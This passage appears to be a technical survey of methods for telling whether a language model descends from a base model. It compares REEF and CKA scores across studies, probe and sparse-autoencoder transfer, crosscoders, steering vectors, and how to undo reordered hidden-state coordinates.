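Some quantised copies score low against their sources, although quantisation only rounds the weights and should hardly affect the representations. In Tang and colleagues' test, the quantised versions of Falcon3-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.839, 0.854 and 0.725, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 among their high-scoring descendants. If the copies in Tang and colleagues' test came directly from the base models, then the test gives low scores for newer models even without further training,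 and post-training doesn't fully explain those scores.

The copies may instead come from the instruction-tuned versions, which people quantise more often because more people use them. The scores fit this explanation better. Debiasing lowered the score between a base and its instruction-tuned version by 0.04 on average, so Qwen3's debiased score of 0.674 corresponds to an ordinary score of about 0.72, close to the quantised copy's 0.725. The other two copies' scores are close to the 0.843 average for base and instruction-tuned pairs.

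Post-training therefore probably explains much of the drop, but nobody has isolated its effect. A tester can do so with little compute by quantising the base model and scoring the copy against the original. That score is the practical ceiling for the chosen prompts and layer. If the ceiling is 0.99, a suspect's score of 0.80 reflects real change, but if it is 0.85, 0.80 is nearly as high as a descendant could score.

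### Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues knew of no Llama-2-7B descendant with more further training than Llemma. They argued that the cost of going beyond it made a harder test unlikely, since Code Llama's 500 billion tokens had already taken 25,000 GPU hours. Alibaba has since trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.5 trillion tokens, starting from Qwen2.5. Zeng and colleagues' Z-scores give these approximate REEF scores for it and other heavily retrained models:

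| Descendant | Base | Further training, in tokens | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 520 billion | 0.82 |
| Code Llama 7B Python | Llama 2 7B | 620 billion | 0.95 |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 700 billion | 0.92 |
| Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 70B | 520 billion | 0.99 |
| CodeGemma 2B | Gemma 2B | 500 billion | 0.54 |
| CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 7B | 500 billion | 0.88 |
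| Qwen2-Math 7B | Qwen2 7B | 700 billion | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 trillion | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 trillion | 0.81 |

The amount of further training again predicts little about how similar a model stays to its base. Qwen2.5-Coder had over five times as much training as Qwen2.5-Math but stayed closer to their common base. CodeGemma 2B and Code Llama 70B had about the same amount of training but are at opposite ends of the table.

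The disagreement over Code Llama 7B is more troubling. This team measured 0.82, while the other two measured 0.995 for the same pair of models with nominally the same method. Rounding in the conversion can't produce a gap that large, so the teams must have differed in the prompts, the token, the layer or some detail of the code. A tester can therefore conclude almost nothing from a REEF score reported without its full settings.

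The choice of layer could explain part of the pattern in the table. If Zeng and colleagues used layer 18 for every model, they read Gemma 2B at the last of its 18 layers, the 7-billion-weight models a little past the middle, and Llama 2 70B less than a quarter of the way through. The scores mostly rise, from 0.54 to 0.99, as the layer gets relatively earlier, which would be expected if later layers change most. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so changes accumulate from layer to layer, and the last layers are closest to the predictions that further training is meant to alter.

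Zhang and colleagues' averages for Llama 2 are weakly consistent with this. Descendants averaged 0.9973 at layer 18 and 0.9930 over all matching layers, so some other layers had changed more than layer 18. Model size is another possible explanation, since in both Gemma and Llama 2 the larger model stayed closer to its base after code training. Scoring each pair at the same relative depth would distinguish the two explanations.

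### Small models trained further on code

Li and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they knew every model's history. They pretrained small Llama-style models with 12 layers for about 10 billion tokens on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The models started from different seeds, the numbers that determine the random initial weights.

They then trained the model from seed 1000 further, either on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories, or on The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. For comparison they put a model from seed 123 through the same further training. It had the same architecture and had learned from the same web pages in a different order, but it shared no weights with the first. A good test should recognise only the models from seed 1000 as descendants of the original. REEF gave these scores against it:

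| Further training | True descendant (seed 1000) | Unrelated model (seed 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.759 | 0.658 |
| Code | 0.557 | 0.580 |

The true descendant still scored higher than the unrelated model after training on stories, but slightly lower after training on code, so no cut-off classifies all four models correctly. Li and colleagues counted both true descendants as misses for REEF, so their cut-off was above 0.759. With the cut-off of 0.5 that Tang and colleagues use, REEF would have found both descendants but also wrongly identified both unrelated models as descendants.

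Three earlier methods that compare weights also missed the true descendant after code training. Li and colleagues conclude that the older methods largely measure how similar the training data is. This criticism is fair for REEF but less so for the other three, which still scored the true descendant higher than the unrelated model and missed it only because both scores were below their cut-offs. Li and colleagues' own method, which tests for traces of the random initial weights, classified all four models correctly.

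By contrast, Code Llama still scored 0.995 after further training on 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. Several differences between the two cases could explain this. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, 200 times as many as the small models, so its representations may have been much more stable. Code Llama's further training was also 15% prose, or roughly 75 billion tokens, which is more than seven times the small models' entire pretraining. Further training only on code lacks this prose, which would help keep a model's representations of English questions intact.

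Model size may also affect how similar a descendant stays to its base. If the small models were 768 entries wide, like the others in the paper, they had on the order of 100 million weights. CodeGemma 2B, the smallest model in Zeng and colleagues' code comparison, had the lowest score. Li and colleagues must also have read a different layer from the one in the Llama 2 tests, because a 12-layer model has no layer 18.

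The two models' scores differ by only 0.023, so the reversal might not recur with another pair of seeds. The low scores are harder to dismiss. The true descendant fell to 0.557 after code training, so heavily retraining a small model on a narrow kind of text can produce a descendant that REEF can't distinguish from an unrelated model. The Code Llama result suggests that this is less likely with a large, thoroughly pretrained base and mixed data, but Zeng and colleagues reported 0.82 for the same model, which makes that uncertain.

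### Pruned models

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing some of its weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. Three Llama 2 descendants pruned this way each scored at least 0.9985 in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Structured pruning removes whole parts of the network. A Princeton group made the Sheared-LLaMA models this way from Llama 2 7B, reducing the hidden state from 4,096 entries to 2,560 or 2,048. Each size comes in three versions, one only pruned, one also pretrained further, and one then tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The columns give the models' REEF scores against Llama 2, first from Zhang and colleagues, then from Tang and colleagues, then approximated from Zeng and colleagues' Z-scores.

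| Sheared-LLaMA version | Zhang et al. | Tang et al. | Zeng et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.9368 | 0.6742 | 0.96 |
| 1.3B, further pretraining | 0.9676 | 0.5726 | 0.95 |
| 1.3B, tuned on ShareGPT | 0.9710 | 0.4235 | 0.95 |
| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.9278 | 0.6310 | 0.94 |
| 2.7B, further pretraining | 0.9701 | 0.6741 | 0.95 |
| 2.7B, tuned on ShareGPT | 0.9991 | 0.9992 | 0.95 |

The first team found the 1.3B version tuned on ShareGPT nearly identical to Llama 2, while the second scored it below its own 0.5 cut-off, which would wrongly rule it out as a descendant. In the first column, further training brings the 1.3B model closer to Llama 2, as if it were undoing the effects of the pruning, but in the second, each round of training takes the model further away.

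Depth may contribute to the conflict. Layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through the 1.3B models, which have 24 layers, but just past the middle of Llama 2 7B, which has 32. A team that matched relative depths would therefore compare different layers from a team that used layer 18 in both. But two of the three 2.7B models show the same disagreement even though they have 32 layers, like Llama 2. The conflict may also come from the prompts sampled, since one set of 200 questions may include outliers that another doesn't. Two of the three teams found high scores, which is some reason to prefer that result, but a tester who needs the answer should run several samples of prompts and report the spread.

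The last row is odd in a different way. According to Tang and colleagues, tuning the 2.7B model on conversations raised its similarity to Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.999, as high as an ordinary fine-tune of the full-size model. Zhang and colleagues report the same jump to 0.999, but Zeng and colleagues report none, and the weight comparisons in Tang's and Zhang's papers barely change before and after this tuning. Both of those teams may have loaded the wrong model for this test, so neither 0.999 is reliable evidence that REEF still works after pruning.

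Zhang and colleagues also pruned Llama 2 themselves. REEF still recognised the model after they removed either up to 90% of the weights in the blocks they pruned or 27 of the 32 layers. But these pruned models predicted text so badly that nobody would release them, and the researchers did not retrain them, as a developer would need to do to make them useful.

The descendants with the lowest scores had extensive retraining. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B by pruning an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, then training the pruned versions partly on the larger model's predictions. In Zeng and colleagues' results, they score about 0.13 and 0.19 against that larger model. Nvidia's two pruned Minitron models score about 0.30. All four models score below the 0.45 average for unrelated pairs.

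### Expanded and merged models

Developers also make models larger. In upcycling, they copy parts of each layer several times to create a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of the copies for each token. They can instead add an encoder for pictures or sound and train the combined model. Both methods produce descendants, because the language weights come from the base.

Zeng and colleagues used AUC to measure how well REEF separates ten descendants of each kind from the unrelated pairs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

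| How developers made the descendant | AUC for REEF |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.963 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.857 |
| Pruning | 0.692 |
| Adding pictures or sound | 0.648 |
| Upcycling | 0.508 |

REEF was perfect on ordinary fine-tunes, all of them from Llama 2, but useless on upcycled models. Its poor result on models that handle images or sound is surprising, because the language part of these models often changes little. LLaVA, which adds image input to Llama 2, has weights very close to Llama 2's by Zeng and colleagues' own measure. The poor result may be partly due to how the test feeds text to these models or which layer it reads.

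In weight merging, a developer averages the weights of several models with the same architecture. EvoLLM-JP, a Japanese model, combines three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B: Shisa-gamma, WizardMath 1.1 and Abel. Zhang and colleagues scored its similarity to the three at 0.964, 0.953 and 0.937, and Tang and colleagues at 0.925, 0.908 and 0.887. The two teams rank the sources in the same order and report roughly similar scores, unlike with the pruned models. The high scores don't establish that each source went into the merge, because all three share a base and another Mistral fine-tune that wasn't used might score as well.

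Zhang and colleagues also tested what they call distribution merging, in which a developer trains one model on the combined predictions of several others. One such model, FuseLLM-7B, scored 0.9996 against Llama 2, 0.67 against OpenLLaMA-2 and 0.62 against MPT-7B. The researchers count all three as successful identifications. But FuseLLM's weights are almost the same as Llama 2's, and it learned from the other two only through their predictions, so by the definition used here it descends only from Llama 2.

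Their three scores for a second such model, FuseChat, are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The three 2.7B Sheared-LLaMA models in the same table have exactly the same scores, so the FuseChat scores are probably a copying error and not evidence about FuseChat.

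## Whether probes, features and steering directions carry over

CKA compares only how two models arrange a set of prompts, and unrelated models can arrange them in partly similar ways. A stricter test is whether the two models share coordinates. The tester fits a tool, such as a probe or steering direction, to the base model's hidden states, then applies it unchanged to the suspect model and to some unrelated models. If it works on the suspect but not on the unrelated models, the suspect almost certainly inherited weights from the base or shares an ancestor with it.

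### A classifier trained on Llama 2

The true-or-false classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on Llama 2 was a test of this kind. They built the examples by joining each TruthfulQA question to a true answer and, separately, to a false one, then trained on four-fifths of them and tested on the rest. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Trained at layer 18, it scored as follows:

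| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | The model itself | 80.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Descendant | 76.4% |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | Descendant | 75.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Descendant | 74.4% |
| Xwin-LM | Descendant | 74.2% |
| InternLM | Unrelated | 50.9% |
| Mistral | Unrelated | 50.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 | Unrelated | 50.6% |
| Baichuan 2 | Unrelated | 45.1% |

The often-quoted 80% is therefore the base model's own accuracy, and its descendants score about four to six points lower. Baichuan's 45% is consistent with guessing, which would score between 44% and 56% in 95% of tests with 300 examples.

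The researchers also applied the classifier to other layers. Its accuracy on layer 24 of Llama 2 was 71%, lower than on any of the descendants at layer 18, so moving six layers within the same model changed the coordinates more than fine-tuning did. The table omits Code Llama and Llemma, so it doesn't show whether a classifier still works after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

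### Repeating the test

1. Check that the base, the suspect and the comparison models have hidden states of the same width. A classifier fitted to 4,096 entries can't read 2,560.
2. Choose examples with two possible labels, such as true and false answers. Split them by question, so that no question appears in both the training and the test set.
3. Run the base on the training set, save the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, and train a linear classifier on it. Check its accuracy on the test set.
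4. Run the suspect on the same test set, read the same layer, and apply the classifier without refitting it.
5. Do the same with several unrelated models and with at least one acknowledged descendant of the base.
6. Train a fresh classifier on the suspect's own hidden states. If that one also scores near 50%, the suspect doesn't represent the property readably at this layer, and the test can't detect descent either way.

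The threshold can make a classifier seem not to carry over when its direction still works. Suppose that in the base model the classifier scores true answers 1 and false answers −1, with the threshold at 0. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, true answers get 4 and false ones get 2. The classifier now labels everything true and is right 50% of the time, although its direction still separates the answers perfectly. The tester can avoid this by subtracting each model's average hidden state before applying the classifier, or by reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The tester must do the same for the unrelated models.

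### Autoencoders trained on a base and run on its descendants

A sparse autoencoder tests thousands of directions at once, whereas a linear classifier tests only one. It is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a request for harmful instructions. To test whether an autoencoder trained on the base model works on a descendant, researchers replace the descendant's hidden states at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much this raises the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token.

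Some researchers now take this transfer for granted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, describes an autoencoder with about 2.1 million features that was trained on the base version of GPT-4o and then used on post-trained versions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the assumption on a Gemma chat model. Autoencoders for the base and chat models had similar losses, but the base model's was worse at reconstructing the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with that direction, compared with 0.98 for the chat model's. Squaring these gives the share of the direction that each captured, 74% and 96%. The base model's autoencoder is therefore least complete for behaviour that chat training strengthens.

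The first tests of this kind date from 2024. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small Qwen model and the first Gemma 2B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports figures for Gemma 2 2B. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the tests to two specialised fine-tuned models, one for mathematics and one for Python code.

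| Base model | Descendant | Loss added in the base | Loss added in the descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | MetaMath (mathematics) | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Its chat version | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2B | A Python-code model | 0.51 | 4.21 |

The autoencoders and test texts differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are valid. In the first three rows, the base model's autoencoder works about as well on the descendant as on the base. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 9B, where the base model's autoencoders raised the chat model's loss almost as little as autoencoders trained on the chat model did.

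The last row shows a failed transfer between two related models. Kissane and colleagues had already found that autoencoders didn't transfer from Gemma 2B to its chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base's, and the Python model is a further fine-tune of that chat version. The student project also measured the direct cosine between base and descendant, which averaged 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. The post doesn't mention centring, so a shared offset may account for part of both values. Even in the Gemma pair, about 10% of the sampled features responded to much the same tokens in both models. CodeGemma 2B, another descendant of Gemma 2B, also had the lowest REEF score among the code models above, so the Gemma 2B family is a useful hard case for any new test of origin.

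The loss that an autoencoder adds is more informative than "loss recovered", which authors often report. Loss recovered compares the autoencoder with deleting the layer's output altogether, and it can mislead a tester because deletion does so much damage. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, deletion raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so an autoencoder that adds 0.10 recovers 98.8% of the difference. One that adds 0.87, which would be a serious loss of quality, still recovers 90%.

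Researchers also tend to leave out outliers. Kissane and colleagues excluded the longest hidden states, under 1% of the total and mostly at the token that marks the start of a text, because autoencoders failed badly on them when applied to the other model. They could fix this by training the base model's autoencoder on 5 million more tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million for a new autoencoder. This is sensible for interpretability but doesn't work for testing a model's origin, because retraining the autoencoder means it no longer measures whether the original coordinates survived.

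These researchers compared bases only with their own descendants, because they wanted to avoid the cost of training new autoencoders. To test where a model came from, a tester also needs to know how badly the base's autoencoder does on unrelated models of the same width. Training a second autoencoder on the suspect model and counting the features that match would be a mistake, because two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states of Llama 3 8B, from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features.

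### Separating shared features from new ones

A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one strength for a given text but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction in one model has almost zero length, only the other model uses it.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their preferred crosscoder had 73,728 features. Both models used 62,373 of these about equally, only the chat model used 134, only the base used 5, and the rest fell in between. In 61% of the shared features, the base and chat directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Only this last figure bears on whether the models share coordinates, and it may be somewhat high because the researchers started each pair of directions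 from the same values.

Earlier crosscoders overstated how many new features fine-tuning creates. The usual design penalised long directions, which could shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even when the base model used the feature. On the same two Gemma models, it produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, and Minder and colleagues judged that 67% of them were wrongly classified. With their corrected design, they found no features exclusive to a medical fine-tune of Gemma's chat model or to a model that Nvidia had trained further on reasoning. However, they studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and their crosscoders did not capture all of the difference in behaviour.

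The features that chat training added are mostly about conversation. Some respond to false statements by the user, and others to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Tests for inheritance should therefore use plain text without a chat template, because base and descendant differ most on the template.

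Unrelated models share features too. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of tokens. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and found that it made Qwen do the same, but they first had to translate it by finding the shared features closest to it and adding up those features' directions in Qwen. A count of shared features is therefore weak evidence of descent, and a tester should instead check whether the shared features have the same directions in both models.

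The same applies to other methods that carry tools between models by fitting a map. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) moves tools between models of different sizes with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does this for steering directions, and *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) rebuilds a direction in a new model from its hidden states on a fixed set of anchor inputs. An affine map between two models of width 4,096 has about 17 million adjustable numbers, and anyone who fits one is again testing for shared geometry.

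### Moving steering directions unchanged

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. The simplest way to make one is to subtract one average hidden state from another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), for example, subtracts the average over all reasoning texts from the average over those where the model is about to backtrack.

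Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, instead trained one vector for each layer by rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. They then put one model's vectors into another without translation. A score of 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the recipient's own would have, and 0 means they didn't help.

| Vectors from | Used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
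|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Mathematics | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |
| Instruct | Mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |

Vectors from a base model keep most of their effect in its instruction-tuned version and about a third in its mathematics version, which had far more additional training. Transfer is worst between the two 7-billion-parameter siblings, where the mathematics model's vectors harm the instruct model. Both descend from the same base, so a failed transfer does not rule out that two models are closely related.

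A successful transfer is hard to interpret because a steering vector can help for a trivial reason. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained vector mainly makes the model more likely to open its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gained 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of what the vector gained. Sinii and colleagues transferred vectors only within model families, so nobody knows how much an unrelated model would have gained. A transfer test should include an unrelated model and a random vector of the same length as controls.

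### What fine-tuning adds to a shared space

If a descendant keeps its base's coordinates, subtracting one model's hidden state from the other's on the same text isolates what further training changed:

δ(x) = h_descendant(x) − h_base(x)

In 2025 researchers computed these differences for 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some versions were trained on false facts or harmful advice, some were trained to keep a word secret, and in one case training on sequences of numbers produced a fondness for cats. The researchers averaged the differences over 10,000 ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on invented facts about baking, the average difference translated into words such as "Cake" and "Culinary". When the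 researchers added an enlarged version of a difference to a model's hidden states, its writing became more like its training data in topic and style.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the experiment in the other direction. It adds the differences to the base model to reproduce the general bad behavior that training on a narrow set of bad examples can cause.

Much of what narrow fine-tuning adds is therefore a constant offset, present whatever the text is about. CKA centres the activations, which removes any offset common to all prompts, so the offset doesn't affect the score. But the offset can cause errors in a classifier with a fixed threshold.

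The trace could also help to identify a model's base. Subtracting entry 812 of one model from entry 812 of an unrelated model gives a meaningless number, so only the right base, or a close relative of it, should give a readable difference. Nobody seems to have tested this as evidence of origin. A test would need a control in which the tester subtracts other candidate bases and checks that the same words don't appear. The method would work best on narrow fine-tunes. In one experiment, mixing an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed the trace, and commercial developers usually train on broad mixtures.

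### Why coordinates persist

A descendant starts with exactly its base's coordinates, and training doesn't push it to change them, because changing them wouldn't improve its predictions. For example, for entries 5 and 812 of the activation vector to swap roles, every part of the network that writes to or reads from either entry would have to change together. A half-finished swap would make the predictions worse, and a complete one would leave them exactly as good as before.

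Fine-tuning also tends to change a model only slightly. Minder and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuned weights stay close to the base's, and that training succeeds even when it can adjust the weights in only a few independent directions. For example, Sinii and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3 to 42.9 by adding one trained vector per layer and leaving all the weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning raised it to 43.8. The vectors contain about 100,000 numbers, while the model has about 7 billion weights.

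Shared coordinates also explain why developers can merge models fine-tuned from the same base by averaging their weights. EvoLLM-JP was made this way from three descendants of Mistral-7B. A tiny network with two internal entries shows why this works. It multiplies its input x by a first pair of weights to get the two entries, multiplies each entry by its own weight from a second pair, and adds the results.

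| Network | First weights | Second weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling 1 | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.1x |
| Sibling 2 | (0.9, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.9x |
| Average of the siblings | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | x |
| Stranger | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 0.9x |
| Average of sibling 1 and the stranger | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5x |

The stranger does the same job as sibling 2 but uses the other entry. Averaging the siblings' weights gives an output halfway between theirs, whereas averaging sibling 1's weights with the stranger's gives about half of what either produces. A tester with two models of identical architecture can average all their weights and measure the loss on ordinary text. If the averaged model predicts nearly as well as the original two, they almost certainly share coordinates. A poor result is weaker evidence that they don't, because siblings that trained for long enough may have drifted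 too far apart to average well.

When two models are trained from different random initialisations, their hidden states need not line up, because which entry carries which information depends on the initialisation. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,096! possible orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits, and all of them allow equally good predictions. Information also need not lie along single entries. If one model's direction for some property is effectively random relative to the other's, the cosine between the two is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, which is why a classifier trained on one model scores 50% on the other. Unrelated models may not agree exactly at chance level, since initialisation can introduce biases, but they should agree far less than models descended from the same base.

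### When a developer has relabelled the coordinates

A developer can hide these signs of descent by reordering the hidden state's entries, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The accuracy of a classifier fitted to the base model then drops to about 50%, and averaging the two models' weights also fails.

Failure to transfer doesn't show that a model is independent. Successful transfer is much stronger evidence of a shared origin, but it doesn't show which model, if either, came from the other. A classifier fitted to one descendant of Mistral-7B may well work on another descendant, although neither came from the other.

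A tester who suspects reordering can try to undo it. The tester runs both models on a large set of prompts and correlates each entry of the base's hidden state with each entry of the suspect's. A standard matching algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, which ignores signs because a developer can flip those too. The tester reorders the suspect's entries, flips signs where needed, and applies the base's classifier to prompts not used in the matching.

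Matching entries takes more prompts than CKA does. With 200 prompts, the best of 4,096 unrelated entries will correlate with any given entry at about 0.3 by chance, and with 5,000 prompts at about 0.06. The tester also has to match the unrelated models the same way, because even a reordering leaves some room to find spurious agreement, though far less than an affine map, which can blend all the entries together. If matching restores the classifier's accuracy on the suspect and on none of the unrelated models, the suspect very probably inherited weights, and its developer would also have to explain the reordering.

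## How similar unrelated models are, and where to set the threshold

A CKA score of 0.8 between a suspect model and a base model is strong evidence of descent if unrelated models score about 0.2, but almost no evidence if they score about 0.75. Researchers have reported unrelated pairs at both levels, so a tester has to measure a threshold rather than take one from the literature.

### Conflicting scores

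Zhang and colleagues compared unrelated models, such as Qwen 1.5, Baichuan 2 and Mistral, only with Llama 2 7B. The scores averaged 0.24 over all pairs of layers and 0.22 at layer 18. Llama 2's descendants averaged above 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.5 looked safe.

Tang and colleagues took seven base models with no known common ancestor and scored all 21 pairs. The debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, from different companies, scored 0.774. The team then added the instruction-tuned versions and repeated the test with REEF's own settings and ordinary CKA. All 84 unrelated pairs scored above the usual cut-off of 0.5, which would have wrongly flagged every one of them as related.

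By contrast, a small experiment by a lone researcher found little similarity between unrelated models. It compared four pairs of models from different families, each model with 1 to 3 billion weights, on 10,000 texts from the Pile. Debiased scores averaged between 0.05 and 0.11 over all pairs of layers, and the best-matching layers reached about 0.2. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which share an ancestor, averaged 0.61.

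| | Zhang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Solo experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | Llama 2 7B against others of its time | Seven newer models, all against all | Four pairs of small models |
| Prompts | 200 TruthfulQA questions | 200 TruthfulQA questions | 10,000 texts from the Pile |
| Layer | 18 | 18 | Best of 81 pairs of layers |
| Ordinary CKA | 0.22 | 0.72 | – |
| Debiased CKA | – | 0.65 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

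Other results fall between these extremes. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports ordinary CKA above 0.5 for many pairs of differently built instruction-tuned models, using general instructions and trivia questions as prompts. Zeng and colleagues' 90 unrelated pairs averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A spread that wide suggests the score depends heavily on which two models a tester compares.

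### What could explain the gap

The estimator can't explain why Zhang's scores are lower than Tang's. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary CKA, which gives inflated scores when there are too few prompts, so debiasing would lower their 0.22 and widen the gap. The token and layer can't explain it either, because both teams used the last token at layer 18. Both also drew 200 questions from TruthfulQA, though perhaps not the same 200.

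The main remaining difference is the models tested. Tang's are mostly newer and trained on far more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. If models grow more alike as they improve, newer ones should score higher against each other. But Mistral-7b appears in both tests, with a low score against Llama 2 and a high one against Llama 3.1, so Llama 2 may be the unusual model.

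A single dominant direction in Llama 2's hidden states would be enough to make it unusual. Suppose Llama 2 has 100 directions with variance 1 and one with variance 50, and an unrelated model reproduces the 100 perfectly but lacks the large one. CKA between the two models would be 100/√(2,600 × 100), or 0.20. A descendant that kept the large direction but replaced the other 100 would score 2,500/2,600, or 0.96. These variances are invented, but the two results are close to Zhang's averages over all pairs of layers, which are 0.24 for unrelated models and 0.96 for descendants.

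A dominant direction can also push scores up. If two unrelated models both have a large direction that tracks something simple, such as the length of the question, they could also score 0.96 while having nothing else in common. A dominant direction may therefore explain Tang's high scores as well as Zhang's low ones. A tester could check this by removing the largest directions, as suggested earlier for Llama 2, and rescoring all the pairs, including Llama 2 against Tang's seven models.

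The solo experiment also uses smaller models than Tang's, and its prompts are varied texts from the web, books and code, whereas TruthfulQA consists of short questions that mostly end in the same token. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, since Qwen3-1.7b is just as small and scored 0.685 against an unrelated model in Tang's test. The prompts are a more likely explanation, but nobody has run both sets on the same models. Differences in the experiments' code could also contribute, as they may have done with the conflicting scores for Code Llama.

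### Untrained models also score above zero

Tang and colleagues also kept the seven architectures but replaced all their weights with random numbers. The debiased scores for these untrained models averaged 0.46, with most pairs between 0.31 and 0.54. This average is twice the score that Zhang and colleagues reported for trained models.

The similarity probably comes from the prompts. A very simple untrained network might give every word a random direction and represent a prompt by adding up the directions of its words. "Who won the war" and "Who won the race" share three of their four words, so their hidden states lie close together whichever random numbers the network started with. Two prompts with no words in common end up nearly at right angles. Two wide networks of this kind would score close to 1 against each other if they split text into the same words. Real transformers also mix in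 word order, and the seven models use several different tokenisers, which may be why the models score well below 1.

Debiasing and shuffling don't remove this similarity, because they correct for the score two models would get on unrelated prompts, and here both models are given the same prompts. Gröger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to remove the effect of the inputs by regression. A simpler check is to load both architectures with random weights and score them on the chosen prompts. If untrained models already score 0.46, the prompts account for a lot of the similarity, and a more varied set may better separate related models from unrelated ones.

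In a test by Tang and colleagues, training raised the average similarity from 0.46 to 0.69, so the prompts and architecture don't fully explain why trained models are alike. They attribute the rest of the similarity to convergence.

### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, are converging on the same representation of the world. They argue that fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks than for one that does a few. They also argue that larger models can represent more possible solutions, so two large models are more likely to both reach the best one.

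Their evidence has two main parts. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images.

Both results use nearest-neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA and found only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. For the language models, they averaged over all tokens, because the last token gave no strong signal, and cut off the largest 5% of values. REEF uses CKA on the last token and doesn't cut off large values. Convergence may well explain Tang's high scores, but the original evidence for the hypothesis doesn't include measurements like REEF's.

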